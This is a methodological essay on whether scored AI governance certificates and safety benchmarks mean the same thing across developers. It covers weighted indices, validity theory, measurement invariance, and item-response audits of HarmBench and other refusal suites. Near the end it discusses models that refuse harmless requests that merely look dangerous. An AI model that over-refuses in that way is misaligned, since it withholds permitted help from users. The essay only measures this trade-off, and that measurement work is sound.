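# Validity of Composite Risk Indices: Can a Scored Governance Standard Certify That Two Independently Built Systems Meet the Same Bar?

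## What is a composite risk index, and what does a certificate based on one claim?

A composite risk index is a single number that combines the scores of several indicators of risk, or of how well an organisation manages risk. One indicator might be how well a developer tests an AI system before releasing it. Statisticians have built composite indices for decades, mostly to compare countries on qualities like competitiveness or sustainability, and companies now sell them for AI.

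A scored governance standard adds a certificate to the index. The standard sets a pass mark, and an assessor certifies any system whose score reaches it. A hospital choosing between two AI systems can then look for the certificate on both instead of studying each in depth. But the two systems may come from teams that worked independently, chose different designs and kept different records, and the hospital is relying on the certificate to mean the same thing for both. How far it can rely on this depends on how the score was produced and what the hospital takes the certificate to mean.

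### Building the index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a manual for building indices that compare and rank countries. It sets out ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to presenting the results. The steps do not include setting a pass mark, because a ranking does not need one. A standard used for certification does, so its writers have to add that step without guidance from the handbook. An invented standard with four indicators shows how the main steps fit together.

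The designers of an index first define its construct, the property they want it to measure, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the construct is risk control, meaning how well a developer prevents, notices and contains serious harm from a system it has released. That definition excludes the developer's profits. It is harder to decide whether to include the model's raw power, and two competent groups of designers could easily disagree about it.

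The index's builders then choose the indicators: pre-deployment testing, misuse safeguards, monitoring in operation, and incident response. The OECD advises builders to start from what they want to measure, regardless of what data they have, and complains that too many indices mix inputs with outputs, such as research spending with the number of new products. An AI index would do the same if it gave credit both for hours of testing and for the share of dangerous requests that the finished system refuses. A developer with an inefficient test team would then earn extra points for taking longer.

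Next, an assessor scores each indicator from the evidence. Some evidence will be missing, and the assessor can drop the indicator or estimate its value. Neither is safe when developers withhold records that would count against them. The OECD gives the example of high-income households, which are less likely to report their income, and adds that no statistical test exists for this pattern of missing data.

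The raw results come in different units, such as hours for one indicator and percentages for another, so the index's designers have to convert them to a common scale, which statisticians call normalisation. One common method sets the worst result in the group to 0 and the best to 100. If the fastest developer contains an incident in 2 hours and the slowest in 102, a developer that needs 82 hours gets (102 − 82) / (102 − 2) = 0.2, or 20. That score depends on the group, and it would rise if a developer slower than 102 hours joined. Scoring each developer against a fixed target avoids this dependence on the group, but the designers then have to defend the target.

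The next step is choosing weights, which the OECD says "are essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. Most indices weight every indicator equally, which is also a judgement and can hide the lack of any empirical basis for better weights. Equal weighting can also count one thing twice. If a single strong team of testers raises both the testing score and the safeguards score, half the weight in the invented standard depends on that team.

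The authors then combine the indicators. The usual way is a weighted sum, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄, where each x is a score from 0 to 100 and the weights w add up to 1. Here are two systems, A and B, from developers that have never coordinated, with every weight at 0.25:

| Indicator | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-deployment testing | 72 | 98 |
| Misuse safeguards | 70 | 95 |
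| Monitoring in operation | 71 | 71 |
| Incident response | 71 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 71 |

A is decent at everything, while B is excellent at testing and safeguards but has almost no ability to respond when something goes wrong. Their totals are equal because a weighted sum is compensatory, meaning a high score on one indicator offsets a low score on another. The OECD lists this as a drawback of composite indicators, which may disguise serious failings in some dimensions, at least if their construction is not transparent. An index's designers can choose a formula that penalizes low scores more heavily, or set a floor, which is a minimum score on a single indicator that applies whatever the total.

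The last step is to set the pass mark, which expresses the bar as a number. The bar is the level of risk control that the authors consider good enough. If they set the pass mark at 70, both systems pass by one point. That choice still needs a justification, because the earlier steps give no reason to prefer 70 to 65 or 75.

### Validity and reliability

In psychometrics, the field that studies how to measure abilities and traits with tests, validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people infer from a score. A claim that an index is valid must therefore specify the inference it is valid for. A mathematics test may be a sound basis for placing pupils in next year's course but a poor one for judging their teachers.

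In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Olawale Salaudeen and three co-authors apply the same reasoning to AI evaluation. They propose three questions for any claim about an AI system: what is being claimed, what was tested, and do the two match? They distinguish a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly (accuracy at arithmetic, for example), from a construct such as intelligence, which can be linked to a measurement only with further evidence. Their worked example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions. They object mainly to people using GPQA scores to support inflated claims about "reasoning", rather than to the benchmark itself. They concentrate on claims about capability but intend the method for claims about risk as well. For system B, "it scored 71 under these rules" is a claim about a criterion, while "its developer controls risk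 well enough" is a claim about a construct.

Reliability is a narrower property, the degree to which repeated or independent assessments of the same system give the same score. Suppose a second assessor reads the same logs and gives B's monitoring 65 where the first gave 71. B's total drops to 69.5 and it fails, although nothing about B has changed. A score must be reliable to support much of an inference, but reliability doesn't guarantee that the inference is right. For example, every assessor might give B 98 for testing because they all counted test reports without checking whether the tests were any good.

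### Who writes the standard, who assesses, who accredits

A certificate also depends on a division of labour, for which there are standard terms. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A developer that checks its own system performs a first-party assessment, and a customer that checks it performs a second-party assessment. A third-party assessment comes from an assessor that is independent of the developer and has no interest in the system as a user. Certification is the statement this assessor issues after finding that the requirements are fulfilled. In accreditation, a separate body attests that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. The "scheme owner" develops and maintains the assessment's rules and procedures.

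In the familiar arrangement, different organisations write the standard, certify against it and accredit the certifiers. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone or accredit certifiers, which is the job of national accreditation bodies. ISO reports that the association above those bodies, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has taken over the roles of two older international bodies. However, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, a certifier may decide for itself whether to seek accreditation. ISO/IEC also allow the scheme owner to be the assessing body, so one firm can both set the requirements and assess whether they are met.

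By definition, a certifier attests only that stated requirements are fulfilled. ISO/IEC add that this assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. If the requirement is a total of 70 or more, B fulfils it.

### Scores already on sale

On 16 April 2026 AIQA Global (2026), a Chicago company, launched the AIQ Score, a rating of how well an enterprise governs its use of AI. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) describes a score that runs from 0 to 200 with a mean of 100, on the model of IQ. It draws on 250 data points, 50 for each of five areas: how well AI fits the firm's strategy, who oversees it and answers for it, how robust the technology is, whether the firm uses it responsibly and within the rules, and how well the firm adapts and educates its staff. AIQA Global compares firms only within an industry, so a score of 120 is supposed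 to be equivalent for a small insurer and a large one, but not for an insurer and a hospital.

Neither the launch announcement nor Shashoua's article gives a pass mark, so the AIQ Score is for now an index without a certificate. Shashoua reports that Chase Malackowski, who wrote the methodology, hopes it will come to work like an accreditation. In ISO/IEC's terms he presumably means certification, since accreditation is for assessors. A pass mark would suit the scale poorly. If the company keeps the mean at 100 as the industry changes, a pass mark of 100 would mean "at least average this year", whether or not average is good enough. Malackowski also stresses that the ratings are reproducible, so that one could regrade a company's systems of two years ago and get the same result. That would be a real merit, but it concerns reliability. Validity needs other evidence, for instance that companies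 with higher scores have fewer AI failures.

Organisations other than AIQA Global also rate AI systems or developers, or plan to. TechIntelPro's *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026) announces a single auditable number for the risk of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades leading developers. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has a draft standard for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its working group approved the first version in April 2026. The standard gives a system seven separate scores, for principles such as transparency and accountability, and IEEE intends to base a rating service and a certification programme on it.

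Some of these products score an organisation's governance, such as its policies, lines of responsibility and staff training. Others score, or aim to score, how a system behaves when somebody tests it. The two results can differ, because a well-run company can still release a model with a flaw that nobody has found. The AIQ Score is clearly a governance score, since AIQA Global advertises that companies can take part without exposing model details, architectures or training data to outside evaluators. This is convenient for the companies, but it limits what anyone can learn from the score about a particular model.

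A product's label does not always show which kind it is. The software company Collibra gives its *AI trust score* to individual AI systems but bases it on what it calls governance signals, such as complete documentation, data integrity and the system's stage in its life cycle. The invented standard is also mixed, since its scores for testing and safeguards can draw on how systems A and B behave, while those for monitoring and incident response describe what their developers do.

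### Three claims in one certificate

If A and B both hold the certificate, a reader can take this to mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim, the procedure claim, is that both systems went through the same assessment and scored 70 or above. An auditor can check this from the records, and it is true for A and B. It could be false for other pairs of systems, though. Shashoua reports that AIQA Global eventually wants to publish "shadow" ratings of every listed company, based on public disclosures. If these appeared on the same scale as ratings that drew on a company's internal evidence, two companies could have the same score without having gone through the same procedure. IEEE's draft allows criteria to be selected to suit regional norms, legal systems and cultural values, so two systems could earn transparency scores on different criteria.

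The bar claim is that both systems reach the required level of risk control. The hospital needs this claim, and the procedure claim does not establish it. The bar claim holds for B only if superb testing and safeguards make up for a near absence of incident response, which depends on how often failures get past the tests and how quickly they then do damage. The weighted sum assumes, without evidence, that each point on one indicator is worth exactly one point on any other. If the standard defined risk control as whatever the total measures, the bar claim would follow from the procedure claim, but the hospital would learn only that the four numbers had been added correctly.

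The risk claim, that two systems that reach the bar also carry the same risk, is stronger still. Even a perfect measure of risk control would not establish this, because risk also depends on how many incidents would occur without controls. Suppose both developers prevent 90% of the serious incidents that would otherwise occur. If A would otherwise have 10 a year and B, with far more users and a more capable model, would have 1,000, then A is left with 1 and B with 100. The bar claim also doesn't require the two systems to be equally well controlled, since one may clear the bar easily and the other only just.

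In its launch release, AIQA Global offers investors, insurers and boards "a comparable measure of AI readiness and risk", but a notice at the end says the company provides no assurance about "risk outcomes". Three weeks later, AIQA Global (2026) announced a chief operating officer who would take the score to insurers, whose business is pricing risk outcomes, and that announcement ended with the same notice. I think the disclaimer is right, given what 250 governance data points can support, but an insurer who reads only the headline will still take the score as a measure of risk outcomes.

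The bar claim is the central one, because the procedure claim is too weak to help the hospital choose and a score for risk control could not support the risk claim. For A and B, the bar claim depends on whether a 71 earned by being competent in every area represents the same level of risk control as a 71 earned by being excellent in most areas with a gap in one.

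## When does the same score mean the same thing for two systems?

Systems A and B both score 71, and the hospital wants to know whether the two scores represent the same level of risk control. That depends partly on what it takes for a score to measure anything, which measurement theorists dispute, and partly on whether the scale works the same way for both developers.

### Two accounts of validity

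*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives the stricter account, arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, because air has a temperature and a rise in temperature pushes the mercury up the tube. On this view, validity is a fact about the instrument and doesn't depend on whether anyone has checked it.

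For the certificate to be valid in this sense, risk control must be a real property, and having more of it must produce higher scores. If a developer's testing score rises because it hired a consultant to write up its old tests, the score has changed without any change in risk control. A certifier who accepts this account needs to explain how risk control affects each indicator, such as how better monitoring leads an assessor to give a higher score.

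Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, attaches validity to the interpretation of a score instead of the test. Someone who uses a score is making an argument that runs from what the assessor saw to a conclusion, and each step needs its own evidence. For system B the argument has four steps:

1. The evidence justifies the 71 under the scoring rules.
2. Other competent assessors, with other samples of logs and tests, would arrive at about the same total.
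3. A system with that total has good enough risk control in real use.
4. The hospital is right to buy on that basis.

B's certificate is weakest where the argument moves from the total to risk control, because B scored only 20 for incident response.

Kane's approach lets a certifier make and support a modest claim without first settling whether risk control is a real property, but the certifier may then never address that harder question. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that psychologists put every difficult question about a test under "construct validity" and then call validation a never-ending process, although physicists do not keep estimating the validity of a metre stick. A certifier could likewise collect supporting correlations for years without explaining what produces the scores.

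Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, also attach validity to claims, as Salaudeen's policy brief does, and note that Borsboom's view differs. Their main rule is that the required evidence grows with the gap between what somebody measured and what they claim. They sort the evidence into five forms of validity, which translate into questions about the certificate:

| Form of validity | Question for the certificate |
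| --- | --- |
| Content | Do the four indicators cover everything that matters for risk control? |
| Criterion | Do the totals agree with an accepted measure, or predict later incidents? |
| Construct | Do the totals capture risk control and nothing else, such as skill at paperwork? |
| External | Would the result hold in a hospital as well as in the assessor's tests? |
| Consequential | What do developers and buyers do differently because the certificate exists? |

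A certifier could answer all of these questions well for each developer separately and still be unable to compare the two, just as two thermometers can both respond to temperature while one reads three degrees too high.

### One pass mark, two bars

The usual way to describe this problem is with a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how many points the score rises for each extra point on the construct. The intercept is the average score for systems with none of the construct. The error is everything else that affects the score, including chance in the assessment. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) applies this model to people taking selection tests, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI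 models taking tests.

Two more invented systems, C and D, both have an actual risk control level of 70. The loading is 0.8 for both, but the intercept is 10 for C's developer and 18 for D's. Ignoring error, C scores 10 + 0.8 × 70 = 66 and D scores 18 + 0.8 × 70 = 74. With a pass mark of 70, only D gets the certificate. The extra 8 points might come from paperwork, if D's developer used to make medical devices and keeps its records in the format that assessors expect.

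We can solve the equation for the standing each developer needs to score 70. C needs (70 − 10) / 0.8 = 75, while D needs only (70 − 18) / 0.8 = 65, so the same pass mark sets a higher bar for C.

The assessor sees only the scores of 66 and 74. The same scores would appear if both developers had an intercept of 10 and D really stood at 80, so nobody can tell from two totals whether D is better controlled or better documented. To separate these explanations, researchers need several indicators and many systems in each group, such as all the systems from one developer or all those from former makers of medical devices.

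Measurement invariance is the condition that systems with the same standing on the construct have the same expected score, whoever built them. Psychometricians test for it in levels, and each level adds a requirement to the one above it in this table:

| Level | What must be equal across groups | What a certifier can then compare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | The structure, meaning which indicators depend on the construct | No numbers yet |
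| Metric, or weak | The loadings | Differences within each group: 8 points of score mean 10 points of construct in both |
| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts | Expected scores across groups |
| Strict | The spread of the error | The chance of passing at a given standing |

C and D meet the metric level and fail the scalar one. Invariance can also fail at the other levels:

- **Structure.** Sühr and colleagues give the example of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may return a number although the robot has no pulse. A developer that has given away its model's weights for anyone to run cannot shut the model down after an incident, so a score for shutdown speed might be just as empty.
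- **Loadings.** If one developer's loading were 0.6 and its intercept 10, its system would need a standing of 100 to score 70.
- **Error.** Suppose two systems both have an expected score of 72, but the error has a standard deviation of 2 points for one and 8 for the other. Their chances of scoring at least 70 are then about 84% and 60%, if the errors follow a normal distribution.

Borsboom and colleagues' formal definition, p(score | construct, group) = p(score | construct), covers the whole distribution of scores, so it corresponds to the strict level.

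Even an expensive, much-studied test can fail to measure two groups in the same way. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) analysed the SAT scores of students who entered 176 American colleges between 2006 and 2008. On the mathematics part, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same standing on the underlying factor. This is a difference in intercepts, like the one between C and D. The writing part showed no such difference, so bias can be confined to one part of a test.

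Psychometricians look for bias in single items by testing for differential item functioning (DIF), a difference in how often groups pass an item after they are matched on the construct being measured. Suppose 80% of large developers and 50% of small ones get credit for a round-the-clock incident team. This gap alone does not establish DIF, since the large developers may control risk better. If the gap remains among developers that do equally well on the other items, the item may be giving credit for headcount. It may also be measuring something important that the rest of the index misses, and the statistics cannot distinguish between these explanations.

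These methods can't detect every bias, because analysts have no independent measure of the construct and have to match developers on the other indicators. If every indicator favours the same developers in proportion to its loading, the data look exactly as they would if those developers were better. Culpepper and colleagues point out that studies of invariance assume at least one indicator works the same way in all groups. That is a strong assumption for a governance standard in which every indicator draws on a developer's documents.

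### Indices made up of their indicators

In the equation, the scores depend on the construct. Psychometricians call an index of this kind reflective. In a formative index, the construct depends on the indicators, because they make it up. In Borsboom's example, if conscientiousness is reflective, people keep appointments because they are conscientious; if it is formative, they are conscientious because they keep appointments.

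Most governance indices look formative. A developer controls risk by testing, monitoring and responding, and it can do one of these well while neglecting another, as B's developer does. The AIQ Score adds up things as different as a firm's strategy and its staff's education, and it is hard to name a single property that would produce both. The indicators might still share a cause, such as a culture of safety or plenty of money. Designers can check whether the indicators rise and fall together, as they would if they had a common cause. But an index that relied on such a cause would be measuring the culture or the money, and the certifier should state that on the certificate.

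This distinction affects how we compare A's 71 with B's 71. The indicators of a reflective index all measure one quantity, like four thermometers in one room, so averaging them cancels out some of their error. If B's scores of 98, 95, 71 and 20 were measurements of one quantity, at least one would have to be badly wrong. In a formative index, all four can be right, and averaging them involves a value judgement about how far a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. Leaving out an indicator makes a reflective index less precise, but it changes what a formative index measures.

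Factor-based tests of invariance estimate loadings and intercepts from how indicators vary together, so they do not apply directly to a formative total, but they can apply to its parts. If an assessor scores monitoring from a dozen checks that all depend on how good the monitoring is, that indicator is a small reflective index that researchers can test for invariance. Bias in the parts also carries over into the total. In the invented standard, each indicator has a weight of 0.25, so a developer with an unearned advantage of 32 points on one indicator gains 8 points overall, as much as D gained over C.

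Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between individuals does not establish what causes change within one individual. By the same reasoning, even a reflective model that fits data from many developers would not show that a developer who improves its controls will raise its own score.

By the 2004 definition, a formative total measures nothing beyond its components, because no separate attribute causes the scores. Under Kane's approach, the certifier can still use the total if evidence connects it to something buyers care about, most obviously system failure.

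### Comparing failures at the same score

Predictive invariance is the condition that, at a given score, the chance of failure does not depend on who built the system:

P(failure | score, developer) = P(failure | score)

Under one test, a score means the same thing for two groups of systems if systems with that score fail at the same rate in both. For example, if 5% of the systems from large developers that score 71 have a serious incident within a year, then 5% of the systems from small developers that score 71 should too. A certifier can check this without a model of any hidden construct, so the test suits a formative index. However, it requires enough records of failures at each score to compare the groups.

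The certifier also has to decide which failures count and over what period. Borsboom and colleagues object to predictive definitions of bias on the grounds that these choices are partly arbitrary. Comparing two systems after six months could give a different result from comparing them after three years. Two equally well-controlled systems can also carry very different risks because their exposure differs. An index that correctly gave them equal scores for risk control could fail a test of predictive invariance by a wide margin. Counting incidents per user would remove some of this difference, but not the part that comes from one model being more capable.

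Psychologists have often treated predictive invariance as proof that a test is unbiased. Borsboom reports that the American testing profession's 1999 *Standards* gave it as a broadly accepted definition of the absence of bias. By then, the psychometrician Roger Millsap had already shown that this view was flawed.

### Why a certifier cannot promise both

In 1997 Millsap showed that measurement invariance and predictive invariance generally exclude each other when groups differ on the construct. In Borsboom's summary, if two groups have different averages on the construct and the same regression line predicts outcomes for both, the score must have measurement bias. A score without measurement bias will therefore generally need a different regression line for each group.

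The result assumes that a single construct underlies both the score and the outcome, that the relations are linear, and that the score contains some error. Borsboom and colleagues allow for exceptions but call them "esoteric". Differences in spread matter as well as differences in averages. *A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis whose committee Millsap chaired, explains that strict invariance and equal regression slopes can both hold only if the groups have the same variance on the construct.

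An example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose a score is perfectly invariant, with an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, so that a system with a standing of 70 on the construct scores 70 on average. Established developers' systems average 80 on the construct and newcomers' systems average 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. The measurement error has a standard deviation of 5. Within each group, the construct accounts for 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8 of the variance in scores, which is one way to express reliability.

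Now suppose a system from each group scores 70. That is below the established developers' average of 80, and some of the shortfall is probably bad luck in the assessment, so the best estimate of that system's standing is 80 + 0.8 × (70 − 80) = 72. It is above the newcomers' average of 60, and some of the excess is probably good luck, so the best estimate for the newcomer's system is 60 + 0.8 × (70 − 60) = 68. If the expected number of incidents a year is 10 minus a tenth of the standing, systems that score 70 will average 2.8 incidents a year from established developers and 3.2 from newcomers. Because the same score predicts different incident rates for the two groups, it fails the test of predictive invariance even though it is unbiased.

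The certifier could make the predictions match by subtracting 5 points from every newcomer's score. A newcomer's adjusted 70 would then be an original 75, for which the best estimate is 60 + 0.8 × (75 − 60) = 72, the same as for an established developer's 70. But after the adjustment, a newcomer's system with a standing of 72 would average 67, while an established developer's system with the same standing would average 72. The adjustment would therefore create the same kind of bias that affected C.

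In this example the two estimates differ by (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages, or 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. The estimates would be the same if the groups had the same average or the score had no error. Reliability also depends on who applies. Borsboom and colleagues warn that a test can be highly reliable in the general population but much less so among self-selected applicants, who resemble one another more. If the standard deviation among applicants were 5 instead of 10, reliability in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

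A pass mark turns these small differences in estimates into different rates of wrong certificates. Borsboom and colleagues prove that when an invariant test has one pass mark and the groups differ only in their averages, a larger share of those who pass are truly suitable in the group with the higher average. In their simulations of groups one standard deviation apart, this difference reached up to 20 percentage points with less reliable tests. The gap between the developers in the example is large, at two standard deviations. If the pass mark and the bar are both 70, and standings and errors are normally distributed, about 96% of the established developers' certified systems meet the bar, compared with 67% of the newcomers'.

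Heesen and Romeijn (2022), in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, corrected some errors in the 2008 paper and proved its main result without assuming a linear model or a normal distribution. Their weaker assumptions are that the chance of passing rises with the underlying quantity and depends on nothing else about the candidate, and that the quantity has a fairly regular (log-concave) distribution with the same shape in both groups. A formative index therefore has the same problem, because its underlying quantity can be the total that an error-free assessor would have given, and real assessors make mistakes.

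So a certifier cannot promise developers that equally well-controlled systems have the same chance of a certificate and also promise hospitals that a certificate is equally trustworthy whoever holds it. Borsboom and colleagues would keep measurement invariance, which corresponds to the first promise, partly because a test can count as unbiased under a predictive definition even when equally able people from different groups have different expected scores. They also quote the statistician Howard Wainer's distinction between tests as measurements and tests as contests. Under this distinction, using information about a person's group is proper when diagnosing a disease but not when choosing between two applicants with the same score.

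A certificate is awkward because developers compete for it while hospitals use it to assess a system. A single pass mark for everyone still seems better than taking points off newcomers, which would penalise the good ones for the record of the others and protect established firms from competition. The hospital can still consider a developer's track record alongside the certificate, as a doctor considers a patient's history alongside a test result.

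The certifier can reduce the problem. Borsboom and colleagues recommend concentrating on precision near the pass mark, where most wrong decisions occur. For an AI standard, this could mean assessing every borderline system a second time, in more depth. The certifier could also set the pass mark above the bar. With a pass mark of 75 and the bar still at 70, the share of certified systems that meet the bar rises to about 99% for established developers and 86% for newcomers. But about half of the newcomers' adequate systems would fail, up from 22%.

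Millsap's result also means that an audit of failures can look clean and still show a sign of measurement bias. This happens when one group of developers is better on average, yet failures are equally common in both groups at every score. The evidence against the index would be even clearer if established developers scored higher on average but had more failures at the same exposure, because the invariant model could not then be right. *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (Millsap, 1998) works out when the regression lines of two groups can differ even though the measurement is invariant. As Olivera Aguilar explains the theorems, the group with the higher average on the construct must also have the better predicted outcome at any given score, as the established developers do in the example.

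Such violations may be hard to spot in practice. In Olivera Aguilar's simulations, the standard statistical test had little power to detect them with only one predictor and more with two. A certifier that keeps only an index's total score gives an auditor one predictor, so it should also keep the separate indicator scores.

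## Do current AI safety scores measure the same thing across developers?

An auditor can run few of these checks on an index that publishes only totals. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, called items, with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Several AI safety benchmarks publish results for each item. Between August and October 2026, three research groups used such results to examine what safety benchmarks measure, and one group compared developers directly.

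Such checks are unusual in AI. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons. About half tested abstract qualities such as "harmlessness" without a clear, uncontested definition.

### Item response theory

All three groups used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that start from a table of passes and fails and estimate how difficult each item is and how able each test-taker is. Here the test-takers are AI models, and "ability" can mean something like a tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of passing an item is

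P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item with b = 0 and a = 1. The chance falls to 27% if the difficulty is 2, and rises to 88% if the difficulty stays at 0 and the discrimination is 2. Discrimination does the job that the loading did in the earlier equation for scores, and difficulty does the job of the intercept.

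The three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of passing, for items that very weak models sometimes pass. Multidimensional versions give each model several abilities and let items depend on different ones. If these versions predict the results much better than a single-ability version, the benchmark's single score combines several abilities.

IRT also explains why easy items help little in comparing models. An item provides a²P(1 − P) of information about ability, where P is the model's chance of passing and a is the item's discrimination. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only 0.065 when P is 93%. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item.

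### What HarmBench measures

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one score per model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) examined the four that might measure harmful refusal, the paper's term for a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or forbidden requests, using complete results for 81 models. Three of the four benchmarks were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with an average of 0.67, still separated the models well enough to analyse.

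The analysis covered 398 of HarmBench's 400 items. Of these, 199 "standard" items are direct requests for something harmful, 99 "contextual" items place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 items are requests for copyrighted text. Two AI models had graded every answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

They then hid a random fifth of the results, fitted different IRT models to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted the hidden results, repeating this for five random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. Always guessing 50% would give a log-loss of 0.693. The last column converts log-loss into the typical probability that the IRT model gave to the actual results (the geometric mean, e^(−log-loss)).

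| IRT model | Log-loss on hidden results | Typical probability of the actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ability, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities: standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The 0.470 makes the single score look worse than it is. A simpler model with one ability, which assumes that all items discriminate equally, reached 0.330. The two-parameter model includes that simpler model as a special case but fitted even the training data less well, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258, which is a smaller gap, but the model with three abilities did better in all five splits.

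Much of the gap comes from the copyright items. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, so these items test something other than a willingness to refuse. The estimated standard and contextual abilities correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. When the researchers removed the copyright items, two abilities still beat one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, or about one percentage point in terms of the last column. A certifier could reasonably treat the remaining items as close to a single scale, but not the full set of 398.

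### OpenAI's models against Anthropic's

In the same audit, Stewart and colleagues tested for differential item functioning between developers. They required at least eight models per developer, which left only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. Average pass rates were similar, at 0.866 for OpenAI and 0.889 for Anthropic.

The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared the developers only within each band. They then used the Mantel-Haenszel method to combine the bands into one odds ratio for each item. The ratio equals 1 if equally able models from both developers have the same odds of passing. To set a threshold for flagging items, the researchers simulated 5,000 tables of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest deviation from 1 in each. They flagged an item in the real data only if its deviation was larger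 than 95% of those maximums.

This strict test flagged 13 of the 398 items. A second method, which used each model's exact ability estimate instead of a band, flagged 17. Matching models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability reduced the flags to 1 and 2, respectively. Matching by type of harm also left only a few flags, mostly on items about cybercrime.

Matching models on a narrower score can remove flags. Suppose one developer's models pass 90% of the standard and contextual items but only 50% of the copyright items, while another's pass 80% of everything. Both pass about 80% overall, so a test that matches models on the total treats them as equally able and flags the copyright items because the first developer's models do much worse on them. If the test instead matches models on their copyright score, the difference disappears. The items worked the same way for both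 developers, but their models had different strengths despite similar totals.

Stewart and colleagues say their results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. They match on copyright ability using the same 100 copyright items they test for bias, so they would miss a bias shared by all the items.

Matching within the three categories also removes a smaller share of the flags under a looser standard. The researchers judged each item against its own cutoff, which about 5% of items (20 of 398) should exceed by chance. Matching on the total flagged 94 items, and matching within the three categories flagged 50. Some differences between the developers may therefore remain but be too weak for the strict test to confirm.

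The samples are too small to settle this. The 32 models are split into three bands, which average about 11 models each across both developers. The models are also not independent, because those from the same developer share training methods. The 11 Anthropic entries include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended thinking. Such overlap can make the developers look more different than they are. One of the two graders was an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which could in principle favour answers in its own style. The models are also old for an audit of October 2026, since the newest from OpenAI, GPT-5.1, dates from November 2025.

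For a certificate, the flagged items matter mainly when a score is near the pass mark. In the extreme case where one developer's models passed all 13 flagged items and the other's failed all of them, their totals would differ by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the actual gap of 2.3 points between the two groups.

The audit also compared 48 closed models with 33 open-weight models. The closed models had a higher average pass rate (0.776 against 0.507), yet the strict test flagged no items, which illustrates that a gap in scores is not in itself DIF.

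### Equal averages, different profiles

HarmBench is one benchmark, but safety suites average several. In August 2026, independent researchers and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published the largest study of this kind, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis to estimate how many underlying abilities would explain the pattern across the 134 models with complete scores.

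One factor explained 47% of the variance in the ability estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that depended on them:

- **Refusal strictness.** Models that do well on HarmBench also do well on SORRY-Bench, another test of refusing harmful requests (a correlation of 0.89). They tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).
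- **Truthfulness.** This factor connects TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with a refusal benchmark called Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** This factor connects AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with a health benchmark called Health-ORSC. It has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The researchers regard only "at least two" abilities as firmly established, because their statistical criteria disagree about the third. They also warn that the abilities' names summarise patterns and are not validated constructs. "Contextual harm" is particularly open to doubt because it may partly reflect how a computer program recognises a refusal. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by searching for set phrases.

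The opposition between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is much clearer, and it can disappear in an average. Take two invented systems:

| Benchmark | System E | System F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 95 | 70 |
| SORRY-Bench | 95 | 70 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 20 | 70 |
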